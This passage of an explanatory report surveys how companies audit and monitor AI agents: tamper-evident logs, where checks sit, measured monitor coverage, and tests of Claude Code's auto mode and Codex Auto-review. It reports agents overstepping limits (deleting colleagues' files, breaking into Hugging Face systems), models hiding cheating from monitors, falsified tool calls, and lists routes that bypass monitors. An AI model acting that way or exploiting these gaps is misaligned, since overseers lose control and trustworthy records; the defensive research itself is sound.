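More audits also require more auditors. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to flag violations by firms. In their model, partial investment in AI can produce a backlog instead of deterrence when people must review each flag, and false alarms then matter as much as the power to detect violations. A reviewer who can examine only 20 cases a month would face such a backlog with the furniture maker's gate, where 49 of the 65 blocks were false alarms.

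### Whether deterrence works on software

Gans and Holden derive their propositions from assumptions that they did not test on real agents. A clerk who commits fraud can lose a job or go to prison, but a language model has no salary, and using it does not normally change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the furniture maker discovers the Northgate payment and does nothing else, the same agent will be at work the following Tuesday. A penalty needs some way to affect the agent's behaviour, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions.

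The most direct way to reduce cheating is through training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviours more likely, so penalising cheating can make it rarer without the model fearing anything. But *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows mathematically that the penalty can also favour concealed cheating. In Hochberg's analysis, a monitor withholds the reward whenever it detects cheating. Concealed cheating then yields a higher net reward on average than open cheating if the drop in the chance of detection is greater than the share of the reward lost to concealment. On a task with no honest solution, the penalty eliminates cheating only if detection is nearly certain. For example, if cheating and concealment each take away 5% of the reward, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating.

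Raising the penalty above the value of the reward helps only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than it flags honest work. A higher penalty also increases the advantage of concealed over open cheating. The penalty may seem to work at first, because concealed cheating starts out rare and takes time to spread. Finding rarer cheating requires a larger audit. Hochberg finds two better remedies: removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that the model exploits, and rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved.

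Some experimental evidence supports this. Hochberg cites a study in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning. OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for not changing the training rewards of samples that its misalignment monitors flag.

Developers and customers can also select among models instead of punishing one. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) assumes that nobody can punish the AI, but that its principal can test it without the AI knowing whether a task is real. An AI whose goals conflict with the principal's must then either behave well on real tasks or risk revealing itself in a test. This approach fails if the AI can tell tests from real work.

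The remaining route is restriction, such as revoking permissions or shutting the agent down. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models an agent that can repeatedly deviate from its instructions for a gain, at the risk of losing access. In one example, each task in which the agent deviates has a 40% chance of producing a warning sign, so a review of three such tasks leads to restriction 78% of the time. The threat of restriction deters the agent only if losing access counts as a loss under its objective. Restriction itself is more dependable, because an agent without access to the payment tool can't make payments, whatever its objective.

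A company that buys a finished model can still put a warning in the agent's instructions. In the coding experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a stated threat of review deterred only one of the models in the registered part of the study, while a plainly stated rule stopped all of them from cheating. Models also respond differently to actual intervention. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, where such agents' prices tend to drift above the competitive level. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, and a request to revise worked on DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices high under every form of oversight.

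Gans has also questioned whether agents' behavior can be predicted from their incentives. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Gans wrote in a post, quoted in *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident* (Weiß, 2026), that some of the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group although nothing in their known payoffs rewarded this, and that he knew of no theory that could explain it. For now, a company has better reason to use audits to find and correct faults than to rely on them to deter its agents.

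### What a usable record contains

Both uses of an audit require reliable records. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical model of the Hugging Face incident, implies that agents have an incentive to attack an audit if they believe it is real and can access it. Investigators of the incident found falsified tool calls in about 7% of transcripts. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that current AI systems still leave a lot of evidence when they misbehave. He recommends protecting the systems that record and display AI systems' actions as security-critical, and treating transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input.

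The log should therefore come from the gate or another system that the agent can't alter. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), a defensible verdict identifies the action and its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Suppose the furniture maker has a gate with a call-back rule, and a clerk named Marsh has logged a call to Northgate. A good record of the bank change might look like this:

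| Field | Entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213, Tuesday, 9:02:14 | Whether entries are missing before or after it |
| Identity | Invoice agent 3, run 5521, with model and harness versions | Which agent acted, and in what configuration |
| Request and result | Change Northgate's account from 2093 to 7716; completed | Whether the supplier database matches |
| Context | Account number came from an emailed invoice | What the agent was relying on |
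| Rule and decision | Call-back rule, version 7; allowed | Whether the gate applied the rule in force that day |
| Approver | Marsh, call-back logged at 9:01 | Whom to ask about the call |

If three agents share one login, an auditor can't tell which of them changed an account. If the record doesn't show which version of a rule was in force when a decision was made, an auditor might judge that decision by a version the company wrote later.

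Completeness is harder to check, because the gate can record only the actions that pass through it. Numbering the entries consecutively makes deletions detectable, but not actions that bypassed the gate. An auditor can look for those by taking an outside record, such as the bank statement, and searching the log for each payment listed there.

### Hash-chained logs

Even if the agent can't alter the log, an administrator might. A hash-chained log makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint. For SHA-256, a widely used standard, nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The following example shows how the chain works, with fingerprints shortened to four characters.

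1. The logger writes an entry that records Marsh's call and computes its fingerprint, a41c.
2. It writes the next entry, for the bank change, and includes a41c in it. The fingerprint of the whole entry is 7be0.
3. It includes 7be0 in the entry for the £18,400 payment, whose fingerprint is 19d2. Each fingerprint now depends on every entry before it.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, such as the auditor.
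5. In the spring, the auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the beginning and compares them with the ones on file.

If an administrator changes "7716" to "2093" in the second entry, that entry's fingerprint is no longer 7be0, so it doesn't match the copy in the third. The administrator could recompute all the later fingerprints, but then the log would not match the fingerprint the auditor already holds. Without step 4, anyone in control of the whole log could rewrite it undetected. Even with hourly copies, an administrator can alter an entry before the next fingerprint goes out.

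Recomputing a long chain takes time, so some systems use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one remains. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million, the company needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyzes an invoice-matching case in which an operator later alters the log, and concludes that an outside audit using such proofs is certain to detect the alteration. This conclusion rests on logical analysis rather than a test on a working system, and it assumes that the outside party received a correct fingerprint before the change.

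Neither structure can recover a destroyed entry, so the company also needs copies. The structures also can't prove that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. If Marsh logged the call-back without making it, the chain will preserve the false entry. To find out whether Marsh called, the auditor would have to check the phone company's records or ask Northgate.

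## Measurements of coverage: which actions the checks reach

FORGE's guarantee assumes that every relevant action passes through the gate, but an agent that can run scripts or open network connections can act without calling any tool the gate guards. Whether the gate checks every relevant action therefore depends on the installation, so coverage has to be measured for each one.

Developers can be wrong about how much their own checks cover. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) describes a gate built into an experimental operating system to check an agent's actions. The first version of the paper reported that the gate covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. For the July 2026 revision, Son rebuilt the test and counted 59 paths, of which 43 went through the gate. Ten of the other 16 reached nothing that needed a check, but six allowed unchecked actions such as storing data or sending messages.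 Son withdrew the original claim. *Metis* (2026), a paper on another gate, explains that such counts are needed because an agent can often get the same effect through different tools, which may not face the same checks. It recommends that each gate come with a list of the routes it covers.

### Where a check can sit

Many of an agent's tools run as separate programs, called tool servers, which the harness contacts over a network or on the same computer. A gateway between the harness and the tool servers inspects the requests that pass through it. A harness can also have its own permission system, which inspects each tool call before the harness carries it out. An in-process engine, such as FORGE, applies a separate set of rules at the same point, inside the agent's own software. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can also reach scripts that the agent writes and runs,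 because programs need the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network.

At 9:02 on Tuesday, a gateway would receive a request to change Northgate Timber's account to 7716. The harness would have the same request and the earlier steps of the run. A kernel check would record only that the harness had sent data to the supplier records server. If the agent instead ran a script that edited a supplier file on its own computer, the gateway would receive nothing, but the kernel check would record which program changed which file.

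### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. Four are calls to tool servers, two are operations inside the harness's own program, two involve other programs that the harness starts, and two are network connections other than tool calls. The other five are handing work to another agent, leaving a job with a scheduler, and three kinds of exchange that involve no ordinary tool call, such as a request from a tool server back to the harness.

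Toyoda and colleagues then worked out what would happen on each path under eight arrangements of controls. An action is "checked" if a control evaluates it, "prevented" if something other than the control's rules, such as a network filter, blocks it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. Some outcomes depend on how a company has connected its systems.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed |
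|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Basic gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system and basic gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| In-process engine | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

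Five paths bypass every monitor placed above the kernel: operations the harness performs directly, connections relayed by another program on the same computer, jobs left with a scheduler, programs that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. A tool that works only in the harness's memory is the one path that a kernel monitor misses entirely.

These numbers come from reasoning about designs, and at least one entry looks doubtful. Toyoda and colleagues list direct operations as unchecked by a permission system, and they give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example. But Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes rules that apply to those tools, so the figure of five is probably too low for Claude Code.

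The counts also give every path equal weight, however often an agent uses it. If the furniture maker's invoice agent can act only by calling remote tool servers, a basic gateway could check all of that agent's actions, but it would miss most of what a programming agent does on a developer's computer.

### What the test runs found

To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each arrangement. Seven were calls to tool servers, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or connected directly to the network. Software fed the actions through a real harness without a model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the computer.

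The researchers checked each control's log against the sensor's record and counted a refusal only if the sensor found no trace of the refused action. Before each measurement, the test software attempted a forbidden action and continued only once the control had refused and logged it. This step guards against testing a control that appears active but isn't enforcing any rules. One of the gateways in the study is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action while its dashboard still shows "governed".

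When the harness's permission system and Microsoft's gateway were both running, they checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unchecked. In a separate setup, blocking all network traffic outside the gateway stopped the two direct connections.

The same gaps can appear in the records that auditors use. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that logs kept by the agent's software may omit the actions of generated scripts and other child programs. An auditor who samples only from these logs cannot select the missing actions.

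For the kernel placement, the researchers used ActPlane, a rule gate that Zheng, Wu and colleagues presented in *ActPlane* (2026). It checked seven of the 15 actions and stopped one of them. It missed the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one direct network message. A product in the kernel inspects only the operations its developers have attached a check to, and ActPlane had no check for these actions. It also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried, so a company would need to retest coverage after updating the operating system.

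The seven actions that ActPlane checked were among the eight that the harness and gateway had missed. Running all three together should therefore cover 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table remains untested. The kernel's score of 13 is an upper limit, and ActPlane fell well short of it even on the paths in the test. The runs used no model, so they don't measure how often real agents use each path or what they do after a refusal. "Checked" means only that a control evaluated the action, so a gateway whose rules allowed every change of bank details would get the same score as one that enforced the call-back.

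### ActPlane's own tests

Zheng and colleagues measured how many rule violations ActPlane catches. Like Tether, the system relies on labels that spread between files and programs. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code (saving a change to the project's history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The rule applies whether the agent or a script runs the command.

The researchers took 38 rules from real software projects and had an AI agent write five runs for each rule, two that complied and three that broke it. One violation in each set was a direct tool call. In the other two, a script or a program that looked harmless produced the forbidden effect.

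ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that inspect tool calls. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the other three detected almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking program. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, or 24%. Many of those runs were designed to come close to breaking a rule, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary work may be lower.

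This matches guardscope's finding that checks on tool calls miss much of what happens after a tool starts running. However, the size of the gap depends on the test. Zheng and colleagues included only rules that a kernel check can enforce, and two-thirds of the violations in their test were indirect. Their result doesn't show how often agents break rules indirectly in real work.

Whether the agent complied after a detected violation also depended on the feedback it received. When ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% when it received a refusal without an explanation.

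A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that call for something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 misses included harmful messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside a separate service, such as a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule for the changes inside services, but it did not inspect the route the agent used. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it.

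That last weakness matches the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed in guardscope. The furniture maker's supplier records are probably in such a service, so a kernel check could stop a script from copying the company's files and still miss the change to Northgate's account.

Inspecting so many operations adds little time. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

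### Seeing an action and understanding it

A check in the kernel can reach more actions than one higher up in the software stack, but it has less information about each. It can detect that a program opened a file or contacted a server, but not which tool the agent called or what the user had asked for. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent. Errico (2026) proposes a standard for such controls, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, and recommends kernel checks as a backstop because they are the hardest to avoid but can't recognise an action such as "send email".

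Many of the rules people want depend on information that a kernel check lacks. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for their agents, and judged that a kernel check like ActPlane could enforce 45% of them. Another 38% depended on file contents, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or communication style. Even an enforceable rule often needs interpretation. For example, a kernel check can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests.

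Using a gateway alongside the harness's permission system gives the company a second record of each remote request, with details of how the harness sent it. But in the table, the combination checks the same five paths as the permission system alone. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements above the kernel adds information but not coverage. Their conclusion holds for the five paths that none of these placements reaches, but it is too strong as a general rule. A gateway that blocks other network traffic also prevents direct connections, which a permission system alone lets through. A company also needs a check in the kernel to cover the five remaining paths.

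Some researchers are trying to get both wide coverage and meaning from one system. AgentLoupe (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads the messages between the agent and its model before encryption and labels each exchange. The label then spreads in the kernel to the files and programs that the agent affects. In one case study, the agent scheduled a job that the operating system ran an hour later, after the agent had finished, and AgentLoupe traced the job back to the exchange that had produced it. In three tasks, AgentLoupe slowed work by at most 8% on average. It only observes, and Bao and colleagues tested its tracing on two cases and did not measure how often the labels are wrong.

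AgentBouncer intercepts requests to the kernel and has an AI checker judge them before they take effect. This combines the coverage of kernel-level monitoring with some judgement, but the checker can judge only the information it receives. For some network connections, it receives only the destination, according to *AgentBouncer* (2026).

### Where existing products sit

Toyoda and colleagues sorted 49 products, research systems and configurations by placement. Twenty are gateways, and 14 of those are listed under the basic placement, which checks one path. Only two entries, ActPlane and a family of platforms that isolate programs from the rest of the computer, are at the kernel level. The researchers think kernel controls are rare because they supply less meaningful information, pick up unrelated activity and must be installed on the same machine as the agent. They classified most of the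 systems from documentation, and the list doesn't show how many companies use each one.

Claude Code has two controls that cover different actions. Its permission rules apply to every tool, but a rule against reading a file doesn't stop a script that opens the file itself. Its sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, does stop the script but doesn't restrict Claude Code's own file tools or the tool servers it starts. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont user guide, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

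The sandbox is also off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless someone has also changed the setting that allows this. Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine to put the shell commands, file tools and tool servers behind one boundary.

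## Tests of AI checkers that judge each action

A sandbox applies the same limits whatever the user wants. It can keep a script away from a secret file, but it can't determine whether "clean up the old files" includes a colleague's files. AI checkers are meant to make such judgements. Anthropic and several outside groups have tested the one in Claude Code's auto mode and found miss rates ranging from under 6% to 81%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode.

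### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers, and only the third reaches the checker.

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and calls that the user's own settings permit.
2. It allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can review these edits with version control, the software that keeps a project's history.
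3. It sends everything else to the checker, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Some users have broad permission rules, such as one that allows every Python command. Auto mode ignores these rules, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the checker.

The checker works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. Only the closing instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

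The checker's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logs. It must also judge what a command will do, including the contents of any script the agent has written. It must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history), and the agent finds matching branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. The checker should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

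### What the checker reads

Anthropic tried other combinations before it settled on showing the checker only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the checker could read everything, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's account of events influenced the verdict. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

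The user's words therefore strongly affect what the checker decides. In *Ajar* (2026), researchers had Claude Code propose a series of calls and recorded the checker's verdicts. Auto mode allowed every call that the user's message instructed Claude Code to make.

Withholding tool results can deprive the checker of facts it needs. If the furniture maker's agent asked a clerk to phone Northgate, this checker would receive the request but not the clerk's answer, so it couldn't tell a confirmed account from a refused one. Anthropic has since given the checker some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project contains uncommitted work that a command might destroy.

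A separate detector scans the tool results for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the text before the agent reads it. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector, mislead the agent and produce a tool call that the checker accepts.

Agents can also pass work to sub-agents. A sub-agent's instructions come from the main agent and take the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asked for would look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the handover, when the checker can still compare them with what the user wanted. The sub-agent's own actions go through the same tiers. When the sub-agent finishes, the checker reviews its whole run in case planted text redirected it partway through. If the checker finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results.

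After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach, but it is instructed not to work around the block. If an unattended agent is refused three times in a row or twenty times in total, Claude Code ends the run because no person is available to take over.

### Anthropic's first results

In March 2026, Anthropic published results on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. For the third, Anthropic generated attempts to leak data.

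| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday harm, and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which checkers may also find harder to catch.

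The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common harmful actions are. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the checker sees 100,000 actions, it catches about 83 of the 100 harmful ones and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400, so roughly five out of six blocks are mistakes. About two-thirds of the blocks would be correct if 1 action in 100 were harmful, but only about 2% would be if 1 in 10,000 were.

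Anthropic added the slower stage to reduce false alarms. In the same example, the fast filter alone would catch about ten more harmful actions, but it would raise about 8,500 false alarms instead of 400.

A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. Scattered false alarms should also rarely bring in a person, since at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty. Three in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but an agent that retries a blocked task may be wrongly blocked for the same reason each time.

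In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the agent would overwrite the shared history of the work, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the checker's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

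### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode in a pilot project with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and tested whether auto mode would block them. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

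That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen while making its changes with a second set that Apollo kept hidden. On the hidden set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists the meaning of user authorisation among the problems the exercise exposed. Apollo sells its own monitoring product, and neither company's account discloses who paid for the pilot.

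Anthropic paid for a test by Trajectory Labs that compared auto mode with its nearest competitor, Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. The two products place their checkers differently. Codex works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond it, such as opening a network connection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which about 7% of actions needed review and the reviewer refused about 1% of those.

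Auto-review also reads more than Anthropic's checker. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually receives the agent's tool results and messages to the user, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It stops the agent's current turn after refusing three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests in a sample of internal use. Some of the refusals in that sample may have been right, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.9%. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that it never checks harmful actions inside the sandbox.

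Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with planted instructions, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, which gave 720 attempts per model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent's model | With the checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

No attacks succeeded with auto mode on, which is a good result for the whole product but little evidence of how well the checker works. Without auto mode, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against the Claude models, so a checker that approved everything would have scored almost as well. The Codex figures are more informative because Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

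The ten runs of a scenario are not independent tests. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. But if every run of a scenario ended the same way, there would be only 72 separate results, and a rate of 4% would still be possible. The comparison between the companies is also out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

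Later that month, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four runs out of five. Such small samples can't establish a general success rate, but they show that the rate isn't zero.

### The independent stress test

Unlike these tests, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an April 2026 study by Ji, Li and colleagues at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, concentrated on ordinary requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named the exact item. Others mentioned only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers that included similar jobs belonging to other people. For each request, an answer key listed the items the agent was allowed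 to change.

The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond the answer key. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes. Another AI model, Claude Opus, labeled each change as permitted or not, and a human reviewer agreed with its labels in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Reversing the other six labels would barely change the result.

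Many of the harmful actions that were missed never reached the checker. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode lets such edits through unchecked. Of the 253 changes, 93 were file edits of this kind, and 51 of those were harmful.

Even among the 160 changes the checker did judge, it missed 64 of the 91 harmful ones (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The checker reacted more to how risky the environment looked than to whether the user had permitted the change. Across all 253 changes, the miss rate fell from 88.1% in low-risk environments to 74.7% in high-risk ones, while the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

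### Rules that nobody had stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a similar product from China. They counted only actions that reached a checker. Claude Code missed 13 of 24 harmful actions (54%), Codex 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three blocked harmful actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

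The researchers then asked what a checker would have needed to know. Of the 143 harmful actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about that limit.

These misses are still failures by Anthropic's standard, since its checker is supposed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. Deleting a colleague's files also does the same damage whether or not anyone stated the rule. But if the checker lacks information rather than judgement, it needs a different fix. Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again.

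| Product | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate starts at 67% here, not 54%, because the checker judged the same 24 actions again and reached different verdicts. In three rounds with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24. A rule gate would have made the same decisions each time if given the same facts.

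The added sentence helped the agents even more. When all three products repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a harmful action in 384 runs. The furniture maker's simplest improvement might therefore be to write "change bank details only after a logged call-back" into the agent's instructions, where both the agent and the checker can read it. However, the experiment shows the best case, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, which made them always correct and complete. A company has to work out its own limits and keep them up to date.

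Some errors remained after the rules were clear. Codex's checker rates both the risk of an action and how well the user authorised it. In one round, it rated 30 harmful actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

Missing tool results also mattered more once the rules were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a separate experiment, nine models judged the actions under a common procedure. They missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations when given the rules but no tool results, and 4% when given both. Anthropic withholds tool results from its checker, which protects it against planted text but also hides facts it needs to apply such a rule.

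### Why the miss rates differ

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after changes | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 ambiguous operations that reached the checker | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues | 91 ambiguous operations that reached the checker | 70.3% |
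| Ji and colleagues | All 142 ambiguous operations | 81.0% |

Most of the spread in miss rates probably comes from the choice of actions. Sending a password file to an unknown website looks wrong whatever the user asked for, but cancelling job 4819 looks the same as cancelling job 4812, and is harmful only if the user didn't want that job cancelled. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and they caution that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in an average company.

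Coverage explains the gap between 70.3% and 81.0%. A company whose project folders contain only program code may lose little when auto mode leaves file edits unchecked, because developers review the code before using it. But if a folder contains live settings or a list of payments, an edit can take effect before anyone reviews it.

The effect of newer versions is harder to determine. Ji and colleagues tested a version from April, and Yang and colleagues tested one from the autumn, with newer models as both agent and checker. The fall from 70.3% to 54% might reflect progress, but the later test had only 24 harmful actions, so the difference could also be due to chance. The newer agent also proposed different actions, so the two checkers didn't judge the same cases.

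### Checkers that read the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A reasoning monitor is an AI checker that reads this text. Auto mode's checker and Auto-review do not read it. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "No call-back yet, but the payment is due, so I'll update the account." A reasoning monitor could use this to detect that the agent was knowingly skipping a step, while a checker that reads only actions would have to infer it from the missing call.

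*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to an agent's reasoning. Reading the reasoning helped when the agent openly described a hidden side task there that had left no trace in its tool calls. The main tests still showed monitors only the agent's actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

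Reasoning can also give earlier warning. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested whether monitors could predict that an agent was about to follow planted instructions. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fell significantly short of the best possible prediction in only 3 of 18 comparisons, while weaker models such as GPT-4o fell significantly short in all 15 of theirs. A company that uses a small monitor to save money may therefore lose much of the early warning.

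*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that monitors limited to actions detected much less than monitors that could read the reasoning. But the models were small, and in the examples the "action" was a written answer to a question, which leaves less evidence than a tool call that changes a bank account.

Anthropic, by contrast, found that its checker did worse when it could read the agent's text. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent that admits to a forbidden plan gives itself away, while an overeager agent's sincere explanation of why its action is fine may persuade the checker. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, likewise warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. They recommend that developers test monitors with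 actions alone, reasoning alone and both together, and include a case of biased reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some of these comparisons, but they use different tasks and measures.

Newer models can also sometimes evade reasoning monitors, as OpenAI found when it instructed models of its GPT-6 Astra class to try.

A company can run an action checker and a reasoning monitor separately. The checker decides whether a call may run without reading the agent's arguments for it, while the monitor looks for signs of intent and alerts someone. If a model hides its plan from the monitor, the checker may still block its action. Trębacz and colleagues recommend using reasoning monitors alongside Auto-review because a model with a hidden aim could write a request that looks harmless.

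### When the agent and its checker are related

In all three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and the checker came from the same company. In Qwen Code they were the same model. If the agent takes "the stale jobs" to include a colleague's jobs, a checker that uses a related model may well read the phrase the same way.

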